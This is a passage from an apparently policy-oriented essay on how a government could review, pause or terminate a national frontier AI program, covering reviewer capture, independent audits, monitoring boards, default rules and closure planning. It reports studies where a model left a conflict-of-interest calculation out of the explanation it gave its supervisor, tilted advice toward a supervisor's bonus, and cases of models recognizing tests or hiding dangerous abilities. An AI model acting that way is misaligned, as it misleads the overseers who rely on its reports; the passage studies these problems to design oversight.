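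The most ambitious reply is an agreement under which rivals stop together and can check on each other. Barnett and Scher call the technical, legal and institutional means for this an "Off Switch". They think the halt might have to last decades, until researchers can justify confidence that it is safe to resume, and they concede that it would be difficult to put in place. People who oppose a halt could still support building the means for one, because the same monitoring would help governments deal with terrorism and other dangers.

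Verification is the hard part. The treaty on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union cheated on it. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that training a forbidden model leaves no comparable physical trace in a data center. She suggests building controls into chips so that they would need a license to run or could not be joined into large clusters. Researchers who proposed a more flexible version thought they could build convincing prototypes in about 18 months, while RAND expected chip controls to take several years to develop and deploy. Rivals have worked together on verification before. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to detect underground nuclear explosions while they were still competing to build weapons.

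A program that starts before such tools exist needs a plan for stopping without them. If a catastrophic danger forced the American project into a long pause, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government tell China, offer evidence of the dangerous ability that China could verify, and propose a treaty. China might suspect a trick or see a chance to catch up. The evidence could also help China, since a competitor can learn that an ability is worth pursuing just from proof that a model has it.

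## Who can judge the program without being captured by it?

Somebody still has to decide whether a safety case is convincing or a test result is good enough, and the people who know enough to decide usually have ties to the program. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry works harder than the public to influence its regulator because it has far more at stake than any one citizen, and he expected most regulation to end up serving the industry. Reviewers of a public AI program face similar pressure. The laboratory could lose all its funding at a review, while the average South Korean's share of the public money for the planned frontier program is about $70.

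### Routes to capture

A reviewer may depend on the same funds as the program. In a small country, one national program could supply processors to most of the researchers who understand it. A professor who trains her own models on those processors may lose them if she votes to stop the program, so she has a reason to vote for continuing it even if nobody offers her anything. It is hard to measure how much this changes votes, because she may also understand the program's merits better than most people.

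The evidence is better on reviewers who hope for a private-sector job. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found mostly the opposite at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, where lawyers who later moved to private firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps because winning showed how good they were. An AI evaluator who wants to work for a laboratory could similarly impress it by finding flaws in its model.

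Reviewers may also share the program's assumptions. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this "cultural capture" and thinks it helps explain why American regulators were so lenient with banks before the 2008 financial crisis. The idea is plausible but mostly asserted, because a regulator who agrees with an industry may have heard good arguments. Most people qualified to judge a frontier AI program believe larger models will keep getting better, and so far they have been right.

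Finally, reviewers often rely on the program for their information. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the timetable for one outside assessment of biological risks. OpenAI gave testers access to its model on 26 October and sent updated versions on 6 November. The testers delivered their final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. They still found a serious fault in an early version, which, with its outer filters off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After they reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test.

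A reviewer who depends on a developer for access can find real problems, at least if the developer wants to know about them. But the reviewer can test only the versions it receives, and the developer can fix a fault that one test finds without fixing similar faults elsewhere. A public funder can guarantee the reviewer's access in the contract, so that the laboratory can't shorten testing when a result looks bad.

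Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a 2014 book on preventing regulatory capture, complain that scholars often diagnose capture too easily. A decision that pleases an industry is weak evidence of capture by itself, because the decision may have been right. Likewise, a vote to continue an AI program is weak evidence by itself that the program has captured its review board. Critics would have a stronger case if they showed that reviewers with ties to the program voted differently from other reviewers who saw the same evidence.

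### What close reviewers know

A funder could exclude everyone who works close to the program's subject, but it would lose some of the best-informed judges. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017) measured this trade-off between expertise and bias in almost 100,000 grant applications to the National Institutes of Health. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had recently cited the applicant's work.

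Well-cited applicants tend to be better scientists, so a simple comparison would confuse favoritism with good judgment. To separate the two, Li compared the effects of permanent and temporary members of the review committees. Both groups had similar qualifications, but permanent members had more influence. If two applicants had the same number of close reviewers but one had more permanent members among them, any advantage for that applicant probably came from the reviewers' influence. Li judged an application's quality by how often other scientists cited the papers that followed from it. She could do this even for rejected applications, because researchers who don't get a grant often publish the work they proposed anyway.

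Among applications of equal quality, each additional permanent committee member close to the work raised the chance of funding by about 2 percent. But committees were roughly 30 percent better at telling strong applications from weak ones when members were close to the work. Li estimated that removing close reviewers would lower the quality of the research the agency funded by 2 to 3 percent. The advantage of keeping them is small, and Li concludes only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

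Citations also don't measure some of the harm. The American Economic Association's account of the study includes the worry that a "clubby" field will put off students from minority groups or rural institutions. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li tells Love that researchers who expect bias against them may also put less effort into their work and applications.

Reviewers do not always favor their own field. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers who worked closer to an applicant's subject gave harsher evaluations. They may have noticed more faults or wanted to hold back a rival. In a termination review, noticing more faults would be useful, but rivalry could cause a false kill.

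These results carry over only partly to a national AI program. The NIH committees divided money among applicants, so favoring one left less for another, often in the same field. A termination review may decide whether the field gets the money at all, which gives every researcher in the field a reason to vote the same way. Li also studied how close reviewers' subjects were to applicants', not financial ties. Her findings support keeping reviewers who know the work, but that support doesn't extend to reviewers who depend on the program for their salaries or processors.

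The funder can get much of the benefit of experts close to the program without letting them decide whether it continues. Those experts could write a technical assessment and answer questions, and people with no stake in the field's budget could then vote. A physicist who has run a large experiment, for example, can usually tell whether an AI researcher is answering the question. Foreign AI experts could also vote, though a country that sees its program as part of a race may not want to show them its results.

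### Changing who pays the auditor

Financial ties are easier to change than intellectual ones. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must have private auditors measure their pollution. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor who reported illegal pollution could expect to lose the client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, found that auditors reported 7 percent of plants as exceeding the limit for particulates, when 59 percent did. They systematically reported readings just under the limit.

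The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They changed the audit rules for a randomly chosen half. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, instead of letting the plant choose, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent engineers remeasured some of the same chimneys and pipes soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

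Auditors working under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited reduced pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the reductions came mainly from the dirtiest ones. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones. This suggests that the old rules had caused much of the false reporting and that replacing the auditors would have done little. Because the plants got most of the changes together, Duflo and colleagues could not fully separate their effects.

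Central payment is the easiest part to copy for AI evaluation, but it matters who controls the fund. The regulator in Gujarat did not own the plants, whereas a ministry that has promised the country a world-class model wants good results almost as much as the laboratory does. An evaluator paid by that ministry would therefore still be working for a client with a stake in the results. A national audit office, or another body with its own budget, would be a better choice to pay the evaluator.

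Random assignment works best when there are many qualified evaluators. Only a few organizations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. If there are three, each will expect to return to the same laboratory about every third review, and will know that the laboratory's staff can make its work easy or difficult. The funder could enlarge the pool by paying several groups to stay ready between reviews, but those groups would then depend on the funder.

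Repeat measurements work well for AI because a second team can run the same test on a saved copy of the model. If the funder has a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests, an evaluator who inflates one result has a 20 percent chance of being caught, and one who inflates five has a 67 percent chance. If an evaluator caught with a false result would lose all future contracts, even a 20 percent chance should deter most cheating. The second team must not know the first team's results, or it may be tempted to match them.

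Bonuses for accuracy are harder to copy because the funder needs a right answer to compare each judgment with. A funder can check a test score, but it cannot check the next day whether a safety case deserved approval. If it paid reviewers for agreeing with a second panel, they would have a reason to guess what that panel thinks. The Gujarat experiment is therefore a better model for paying the people who measure a program than for paying those who judge whether it should continue.

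### A board that stopped a heart trial

Doctors who run clinical trials often have strong hopes for the treatment, and the sponsor may have invested heavily in it. Large trials therefore often have a data monitoring board of doctors and statisticians from outside the trial, sometimes with an ethicist. Its members should have no financial interest in the result. During the trial, they can see how patients in each group are doing, but the investigators can't. They use statistical boundaries for stopping the trial but can also weigh other evidence.

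The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows why this separation can matter. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, many American doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the extra beats, hoping to prevent these deaths. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began CAST in 1987 to find out whether the drugs did prevent them. Patients entered the main comparison only after a drug had suppressed their extra beats, so the treatment was already succeeding by the usual measure.

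The trial's designers were so confident the drugs would help that they planned a statistical test only for benefit. Before seeing any results, the monitoring board asked for a boundary for harm as well. At its early reviews, the board saw the two groups under coded labels, so its members did not know whether the group with more deaths was taking the drugs or a placebo. This kept them from explaining away an unexpected result.

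In April 1989 the board recommended stopping two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The institute accepted the advice within days. It continued testing the third drug, moricizine, but stopped that trial in 1991 after early signs of harm and little prospect of benefit.

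The board could only advise, but the institute would have found it very hard to explain why it was still giving patients drugs that its own experts thought were killing them. Advice about an AI program may be easier to ignore because the evidence may be less clear than a count of deaths. The board may have to report that a safety case has gaps or that a model seems to recognize its tests. A minister can dispute such findings for months, particularly if the board's report is secret.

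An AI funder could copy the flow of information by having evaluators send their results to the board before the laboratory's managers or the minister saw them, so that nobody could ask for a more favorable test first. The board would keep the results confidential during the review and publish them afterwards, except for details that would help someone misuse the model. It would also need to hear from the laboratory, because an odd score may have an innocent explanation, but it could record its own interpretation first.

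CAST is a famous success, so it doesn't show how often monitoring boards give good advice. A heart trial can also choose its board from thousands of cardiologists who aren't involved in it, whereas a national AI program would have fewer independent people to choose from. Fixed terms and a ban on taking money from the program for some years afterwards would help keep board members independent, but would also make it harder to recruit anyone who hopes to work in the field.

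### Could AI systems do the reviewing?

Independent experts are scarce, which makes AI reviewers attractive. An AI system has no grant to protect and can read every training log. It could still repeat human errors, including the escalation of commitment that Staw studied in business students.

Barkett and colleagues ran OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, through Staw's task 2,000 times and found the reverse of his result. The model gave the failing division an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million when it had chosen that division itself, and $5.18 million when somebody else had chosen it. A recovering division got about $14 million either way.

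The model was less sensible as an adviser. When a finance executive wanted to put more money into a failing division, the model supported the plan in none of 500 trials, but it supported moving money away from that division in only 13 percent of trials. When that division was recovering, the model supported moving money out of it 86 percent of the time. A reviewer is not much help if it opposes both putting more money into a failing project and moving the money elsewhere, or if it avoids escalation but also gives up on projects that are succeeding.

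Group decisions and personal stakes changed the results. When two copies of the model discussed the decision and one had the final say, they escalated in 46 percent of trials, compared with 99 percent when they decided as equals. The 99 percent result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because the averages Barkett and colleagues report for the two arrangements do not fit their overall average. In another version, the model played an executive who had championed the failing division for more than 20 years, owned stock options tied to it and had a child's college fees to pay. It gave the division 69 percent of the money on average. The model may only have been playing a selfish character accurately, but a funder still should not describe an AI reviewer as a member of the program's team.

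A much smaller change can also affect a model's advice. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut spending, for example on research. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the company's income reached a target. In some trials income was just above the target, and in others it was just below, so that a cut would secure the bonus. The researchers also varied two sentences in the instructions, which said whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board of directors or an outside auditor. Every version told the model to be objective.

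When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive increased their recommended cuts by 8.1 percentage points, compared with 4.3 points for those reporting to the auditor and 3.5 for those reporting to the board. The difference between the chief executive and the auditor could be chance, but the difference between the chief executive and the other two combined is less likely to be. The models showed no such pattern when the spending could not affect the bonus. In a follow-up, four models responded more strongly when the bonus belonged to their supervisor than when it belonged to another executive.

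The effect is modest and may not apply to every model. Three of the eight showed no significant increase under the chief executive, and most of the eight are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Still, in one example the model calculated in its working notes that a cut would earn the chief executive the bonus, but left the calculation out of the explanation it sent him. Someone who reviewed only that explanation would have missed the conflict of interest. So and Imas found that some changes to the instructions reduced the effect, but a general disclosure of conflicts did not remove it. A ministry that uses an AI reviewer should therefore have it report to an office outside the program, and should test whether its verdict changes when a different supervisor is named.

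An unbiased reviewer also needs good judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experts would prefer. It used 92 pairs, chosen because an expert strongly and confidently preferred one proposal, and other experts agreed with that preference about 77 percent of the time. In August, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

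Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got fewer than a third of the other 18 right. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it. A funder comparing teams with the same goal would need this kind of judgment. Models' stated probabilities also changed by up to 25 percentage points when the researchers reversed the order of the proposals. A funder can reduce that problem by running every comparison in both orders.

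The human experts were not very consistent either. They agreed with other experts only 53 percent of the time before discussing the proposals, and 68 percent of the time afterward when counting only judgments they were strongly confident in. They had about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion, and a reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. A termination review can give its reviewers weeks and use the same method, in which they score the evidence independently, discuss their disagreements, and then record a final score and their confidence in it.

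Human review is also erratic when the decision matters. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees judged the same papers. They disagreed on whether to accept roughly one paper in four, and a second run of the process would have rejected around half of the accepted papers. A funder that rejects AI reviewers as unreliable should check its human reviewers in the same way.

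AI reviewers already seem useful for finding faults. Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents write papers on the research questions behind two unpublished human papers, then asked the human authors to grade the agents' papers. The human authors clearly rejected both. AI reviewers had read the agents' drafts over dozens of rounds and never recommended acceptance, and they had raised many of the faults the human authors later found. Since both papers were bad, the experiment does not show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one.

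A board could therefore ask several AI systems to list weaknesses in a program's evidence, and then check each weakness itself before deciding. Checking a false complaint would take some time, but missing a real fault could do far more harm. The systems should come from different developers, because a laboratory may well use a model to draft its safety case, and Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models tend to favor text they wrote themselves.

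A laboratory with access to an AI reviewer can test a thousand drafts of its safety case on the model to learn which one it rates highest, which it could not do with a human board. The funder can make this practice less useful by choosing the AI reviewers after the laboratory has submitted its evidence.

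## Who should hold the power to stop, and what should happen if nobody decides?

Reviewers can tell a funder that a program is failing, but somebody must then act on the advice, and doing nothing is often easiest. The default rule determines what happens if nobody acts. American legislators have passed laws to close military bases unless Congress objected, end state agencies unless the legislature renewed them, and cut spending unless Congress reduced the deficit.

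### Closing bases unless Congress objects

A 1977 law made the Defense Department study every large base closure at length, and opponents could challenge the studies in court. According to Mayer's *The Limits of Delegation*, Congress also banned some of the studies and blocked money for particular closures. The Mercatus Center notes that no major base closed between 1977 and 1988. Members of Congress could agree that the country had too many bases while each defended their own local base.

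In 1988 Congress created an independent commission for military base realignment and closure. The Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* describes how the process later worked. The defense secretary proposed a list of bases, using published criteria that put military value ahead of savings. GAO checked the data. The commission held open hearings, visited bases and could change the list. The president then accepted the whole list or sent it back. If he accepted it, Congress had 45 days to reject the whole list. If Congress did nothing, the Defense Department had to start the closures within two years and finish them within six.

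Congress could reject a list of base closures only by passing a resolution. The president, who had just approved the list, could veto the resolution, and overriding him took two-thirds of each chamber. Nobody could amend the list, so members could not trade votes to save individual bases, and those with no base on it had little reason to help the others.

Large majorities defeated the attempts to reject a list, by 381 votes to 43 in the House in 1989, 364 to 60 in 1991, 343 to 75 in 1995 and 324 to 85 in 2005, and by 83 to 12 in the Senate in 1993 (Davis 2013, *“Fast Track” Legislative Procedures*). The five rounds closed 121 major bases, according to *The Political Economy of Military Base Redevelopment*. This shows that the process could close bases, but not that it always chose the right ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment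 and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025) reports that the closures had cost $64.5 billion by 2020, about 50 percent more than planned, and that GAO doubts the Defense Department's claim that they save $12 billion a year.

Congress could hardly block a list, but it could refuse to allow another round. The last authorization expired in 2006. The department asked for a new round in every budget from 2013 to 2018, and Congress refused each time. Mayer thinks the process worked well until the 1995 round, when President Clinton arranged for private contractors to keep jobs at two air bases on the list, in California and Texas. Many in Congress thought he was favoring two large states before an election.

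Senators later stopped a similar process even earlier, before its commission had any members. In 2018 Congress created the commission to recommend which veterans' hospitals and clinics to close. In June 2022 a bipartisan group of senators announced that they would not let the nominations proceed, according to Government Executive's *Senators Spike a Plan to Close Hundreds of VA Facilities* (2022). The Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee's *Tester, Manchin, Rounds, Colleagues Statement on Bipartisan Opposition* said this ended the process. Without commissioners, there was no list of closures to take effect by default.

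An AI law could avoid this problem by giving the review to an existing body and withholding the next tranche while that body lacks a quorum. The single list would be harder to copy. A ministry with six AI programs could put several on one list, but a country with one flagship program has nothing to combine it with, and everyone who benefits from the program will unite against closing it.

### Ending agencies unless the legislature renews them

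A sunset law ends an agency on a set date unless the legislature votes to keep it. *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002) reports that Colorado passed the first in 1976 and that 36 states had one by 1982. William Douglas had proposed a similar idea in the 1930s, when he ran the agency that regulates American stock markets. He told President Roosevelt that the government should abolish every agency within ten years of creating it, before the industry it regulated captured it. Douglas recalled that the suggestion delighted Roosevelt, but that he did nothing about it.

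A sunset date helps an agency's critics, because blocking a bill is much easier than passing one. *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?* (McNeely, 1994) reports that states ended about 13 percent of the agencies they reviewed between 1976 and 1989. The Defense Department, by comparison, refused to certify only about 1.5 percent of its major programs. But most of the agencies that states ended were minor, and many were ended in the first few years.

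By 1990, 12 of the 36 states that had adopted sunset reviews had stopped using them. The reviews took a lot of time and money, attracted heavy lobbying but few ordinary citizens, and ended fewer agencies than people had hoped. States that were satisfied with their laws had generally put less emphasis on termination and used the reviews to improve agencies instead. In Texas, one of the more successful states, the sunset commission reported in 2001 that the state had abolished 44 agencies since 1978 and merged another 11, and that every dollar spent on the reviews had earned the state $42.50. The commission had a reason to report a high figure, since legislators had nearly abolished it in 1993.

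Renewal probably became routine partly because a sunset date arrives regardless of how an agency is performing. Legislators have to decide whether the state needs, say, an insurance regulator, and the answer is nearly always yes. A published test result would give them a more specific question. The usual interval, which the Mercatus Center puts at four to twelve years, is also too long for AI, because several generations of models would be released in that time.

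### Cutting spending unless Congress reduces the deficit

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 tied automatic spending cuts to federal deficit targets, which fell from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011). If the forecast deficit was too far above the year's target, the president had to cut the difference, half from defense and half from other programs. Within each half, most programs lost the same percentage. Social Security, Medicaid and several others were exempt. Senator Phil Gramm later said that he and his coauthors had never wanted the cuts, and had meant the threat of them to "force compromise and action."

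The record of the cuts is in Keith (2004), *Budget Sequesters*:

| Budget year | Cut ordered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $11.7 billion | Took full effect |
| 1988 | $20.0 billion | A budget agreement replaced it after two months |
| 1990 | $16.1 billion | Congress reduced it to $4.55 billion |

Lawmakers accepted the 1986 cut largely because they knew its size when they passed the act, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center. Later cuts depended on how far the government missed its target, so they could be very large. In October 1990 the White House budget office forecast a deficit of $147.3 billion for the coming year, against a target of $64 billion. The act would have required the president to cut defense by 34.7 percent and other covered programs by 31.6 percent. Instead, President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders agreed on a five-year plan to reduce deficits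 by $500 billion, and Congress replaced the targets with limits on new legislation.

The threat did produce a compromise, as Gramm had wanted. But in the three years with cuts, the deficit still averaged about $60 billion above target. The act also punished the wrong people, since a program that Congress had already trimmed lost the same percentage as one that had grown, and supporters of exempt programs had less reason to negotiate. Because the act relied on a single forecast each August, the government could also meet a target by delaying a payment or selling an asset.

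Congress loosened the deficit rule while fixing a legal flaw in it. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the trigger because it let the head of GAO, an officer of Congress, tell the president what to cut. In 1987 Congress gave that job to the White House budget office, and in the same law raised the 1988 deficit target from $108 billion to $144 billion and postponed the deadline for a balanced budget by two years.

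A later version of the rule, enacted in 2010, requires automatic cuts if new tax and benefit laws add to the deficit, but Congress has avoided all such cuts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026). Congress left all or part of the cost of 82 measures out of the calculation, and five laws erased the running balance. The most recent of the five did so in one paragraph of a bill that also funded the government. The rule exempts emergencies, but exclusions that Congress wrote into new laws removed more than twice as much from the five-year total as that exemption did, so a stricter definition of an emergency would not have made the rule work.

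Some automatic cuts have lasted. A 2011 law required automatic cuts if Congress did not agree on $1.2 trillion of savings. It didn't, so the cuts began in 2013, and Congress has since extended them to 2032, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration as a Budget Enforcement Process* (2025). The remaining cuts mostly take a small percentage from benefit programs such as Medicare, and lawmakers can use the savings from each extension to pay for something else.

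The size of an AI program's penalty should be known in advance and should not grow as the results get worse. Losing the next tranche of funding meets both conditions. A government could threaten to penalize the country's other AI research too, but it would find it harder to follow through.

### Choosing the default and the decider

If nobody decides after a trigger is met, the default should be whatever action the trigger justifies without further evidence. In the earlier hypothetical program, a missed milestone justified stopping with $2 billion left to spend but not with $1 billion left, so funding should lapse by default only in the first case. For safety triggers, stopping is the better default however much money is left, because the possible harm is much larger than the budget.

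Funding a program in tranches makes a stop by default much easier to enforce. If the legislature has approved only the first tranche, the program's supporters have to win another vote to continue, and nobody has to take back money already approved. Sunset laws also reverse the usual advantage of the side that wants to continue, but tranches tie the vote to a recent result.

A government can also abuse a rule that stops a program by default when nobody decides. In September 2026 President Trump moved to cancel almost $1 billion that Congress had approved, according to CBS News' *Trump cancels nearly $1 billion in spending approved by Congress*. He used a "pocket rescission," in which a president asks Congress to cancel money so late in the budget year that the money expires before Congress has to answer. Some lawmakers in both parties called this illegal. A minister who disliked an AI laboratory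 could get a similar result by delaying its test until the funding ran out.

The rule should therefore treat the laboratory's failures differently from the funder's. If the laboratory misses the threshold or refuses to hand over its model, the next tranche should lapse. If the funder does not run the test on time, the laboratory should keep receiving its current monthly payment for a limited period but should not start any work that needs safety approval.

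The grounds for stopping also need limits. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a rule that would give political appointees more power over awarding and cancelling research grants. Congress has blocked it only until 11 December, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses*. The center campaigns against the rule, and a defender could reply that voters elect a president to set priorities. For that reason, an AI contract should still allow policy changes that are made openly.

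Different people should judge progress and safety. Elected politicians should decide whether a national model is worth another $2 billion, because the answer depends on what else the money could buy. They are poorly placed to judge a safety case, and the minister who announced the program has a reason to accept a weak one.

The minister and the safety board should each be able to stop the program alone on safety grounds. Suppose each would recognize 80 percent of dangerous models, independently of the other. Requiring both to agree would stop only 64 percent of those models, while letting either act alone would stop 96 percent. Letting either act alone would also stop more sound programs by mistake. If each wrongly stopped 10 percent of them, again independently, they would stop 19 percent between them. That trade-off is worthwhile when the concern is safety but not when it is lack of progress,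 so the board should have no say in decisions about progress.

The board also needs a way to hear about problems that managers would prefer to settle quietly. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel for technical staff who disagree with a safety decision. The project would have to resolve the disagreement, not just record it. Someone else could argue the employee's case so that the employee stays anonymous.

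### Making evasion costly

No legislature can fully bind its successor. If a parliament promises to stop an AI program in 2029, a later one can pass a law in 2028 that cancels the promise. In the United States, one chamber can change some of the rules without a new law, because each chamber controls its own procedure. Davis notes that the base-closure law let any member call for a vote on rejecting a list, but in 2005 the House gave that power to the majority leader alone. The House could not, by itself, have changed what happened to the bases if Congress did nothing. The default for an AI program therefore belongs in a law, where changing it takes both chambers and usually the president.

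A kill criterion can still make evasion slow and embarrassing. Requiring a separate recorded vote would help a little, though a single line in a large budget bill could later override that requirement. Leaving the later funding tranches out of the budget is stronger, because repealing the criterion would not provide the money.

A contract between the ministry and the laboratory is weaker than it looks because, when a threshold is missed, both parties may want to continue and can agree to change it. A third party with its own money at stake could prevent this. For example, a partner government or a group of companies could contribute a fifth of the budget on the condition that it gets its unspent share back if anyone waives a criterion.

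Some waivers will be justified, so people would be tempted to repeal a rule that allowed none. But a defense secretary can certify an overrunning weapons program any number of times, so the secretary risks little by signing each certification. A better rule would allow one waiver and limit how long it lasts and how much the laboratory can spend during it. The minister would publish which threshold the laboratory missed and what result would justify continuing when the waiver ends. Voters could then check whether the laboratory achieved that result.

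### Planning the end before the start

People have good reason to fight a program's closure if they don't know what would happen to them afterward. The Defense Acquisition University's *Smart Shutdown Guidebook* says the Defense Department had no formal process for ending a program and no training in how to do it. Claude Bolton, who ended more than 70 programs and contracts as an Air Force and Army official, writes in the foreword that he wished such processes had existed then. The guidebook recommends thinking about closure while planning the program, including who will own the data and where the staff will go.

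According to the guidebook, employees with uncertain prospects spend their time looking for jobs or work slowly to delay the closure. Others leave early, taking knowledge that the closure team needs. An AI program could promise everyone several months' notice, help finding another job, and a bonus for staying until their part of the closure is finished. Regular announcements also matter because rumors of a rescue make people put off leaving.

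**Contracts and equipment.** Contracts for electricity, data licenses and rented processors may run for years, so each should state the price of leaving early or let the ministry transfer it. Processors lose value quickly. If the projects that would receive them are agreed on in advance, the processors could be back in use within weeks, and other researchers would have a reason to support the closure.

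The laboratory should publish its failed experiments as well as its successes, because the next team could otherwise pay to repeat the failures. According to the guidebook, busy programs rarely keep orderly files, so the contract should require usable records from the first month. If the program ended for safety reasons, the safety board should remove anything that would help someone reproduce the danger before publication.

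**Model weights.** Anyone who has a model's weights, or parameters, can run it. A trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Theft becomes easier during a closure, when people are leaving and equipment is changing hands. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found companies may be unable to protect weights from a determined state without government help. The plan should therefore list every copy, including earlier versions and those that contractors hold, and name the office that will take custody. That office could keep one encrypted copy offline for safety research, require two people to open it, and confirm that the laboratory has deleted the rest. Governments can lose track even of physical material, as the United States did when the CIA kept shellfish toxin after Nixon had ordered its destruction.

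Military base closures suggest that planning of this kind can reduce opposition. Towns near a closing base could form an authority to redevelop the land, and the government gave them grants and sometimes the land itself. This help probably made the closure lists easier to accept, though the voting rule may have mattered more. *The Political Economy of Military Base Redevelopment* warns that the help also gave local interests something new to lobby for.

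Closures often cost more than planned, partly because problems such as polluted ground appear late, so the funder should set the money aside at the start. But generous closure terms weaken the threat of termination, which is supposed to discourage weak applicants. The funder can limit this effect by protecting employees and suppliers but letting the laboratory's owners lose their investment.

### Draft criteria for an invented program

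The country, program and thresholds in this illustrative draft are invented. A real funder would have to test the thresholds on existing models first.

A parliament plans to spend $5 billion over five years, starting in January 2028, on a general-purpose model for the country's companies and public services. It approves $1 billion for two years of pilot models and puts $0.2 billion in a reserve for closing the program. It will hold later votes on $1.8 billion for a large training run in 2030 and $2 billion for improving and operating the model in 2031 and 2032.

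| Part | Progress | Need | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of 1,000 unseen work tasks that the laboratory's best model completes | The same score, compared with that of the best free model after a small separate team has adapted it | Twelve safety claims, each with the evidence it requires, and tests for listed dangerous abilities |
| Threshold | Below 60 percent in 2029 or 75 percent in 2030 | More than 5 points behind | Any claim without adequate support, or any listed ability that safeguards do not contain |
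| Date | 30 September 2029 and 2030 | The same days | Before the large training run and before public release; ability tests every month |
| Measurer | National measurement institute | National measurement institute | Two outside groups that the national audit office chooses and pays |
| Decider | Science minister | Parliament, in a separate recorded vote | Five-member safety board, with four votes needed to proceed |
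| Default | The next tranche lapses after 60 days | The next tranche lapses after 90 days | Work on the model stops at once; remaining tranches lapse after 12 months without approval |
| Waiver | One, for six months and $100 million, with published reasons | One, for 12 months, by the same vote | None |

If the laboratory misses both the progress and the need thresholds, the program ends and no waiver is allowed. If it misses only one, a termination review begins, and the default applies unless the decider acts. The need threshold lets the laboratory trail a free model by up to 5 points because the country is willing to accept a somewhat weaker model if it controls that model.

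Suppose that in September 2029 the laboratory's model completes 58 percent of the tasks and the adapted free model completes 61 percent. The laboratory has missed the progress threshold by 2 points but is close enough to the free model. On 1,000 tasks, a model with a true success rate of exactly 60 percent would score 58 or less about one time in ten, so the miss is weak evidence of failure. The minister grants the waiver, and the institute repeats the test six months later with new tasks. Spending up to $100 million is reasonable before a decision about $3.8 billion.

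The draft works here only if the minister acts. If an election fell within the 60 days, a caretaker government might not decide, and a promising program would end because of the election's timing. Extending the deadline during elections would fix this, but it would give later governments a precedent for other extensions. The laboratory can also predict that a score of 58 will earn a waiver, so 60 percent is no longer the real threshold. Using 4,000 tasks would halve the margin of error and make a narrow miss harder to excuse.

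**A rival's breakthrough.** Suppose instead that the laboratory's model scores 70 percent, well above its target, but a foreign company released a free model in August that scores 82 percent once the small team has adapted it. Because the laboratory is 12 points behind, parliament must vote within 90 days or the $1.8 billion lapses. Members can ask whether the large training run would close the gap, and whether the country could adapt the foreign model and use the processors for something else.

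Supporters of the program will reply that the foreign company could charge for its next version or keep it secret. That is a reasonable concern, but the country had already allowed 5 points for independence, and they are now asking for 12. Parliament can agree to this in a single vote, and it may well do so, because a rival's success can make a government spend more, as happened in South Korea.

The dates are another weakness. If the foreign company released its model in January 2030, the laboratory would already have the $1.8 billion, and nobody would have to compare the models until September. An inexpensive monthly comparison could trigger an early review, but parliament would need a way to recover the unspent money.

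The laboratory passes both tests and asks to start the large training run. The board finds good support for 11 of the 12 claims in the safety case. The two outside groups disagree about the last claim, that testers would notice if the model were hiding a dangerous ability. Three board members vote to proceed and two vote against. Three votes are not enough to approve the run, so it does not start.

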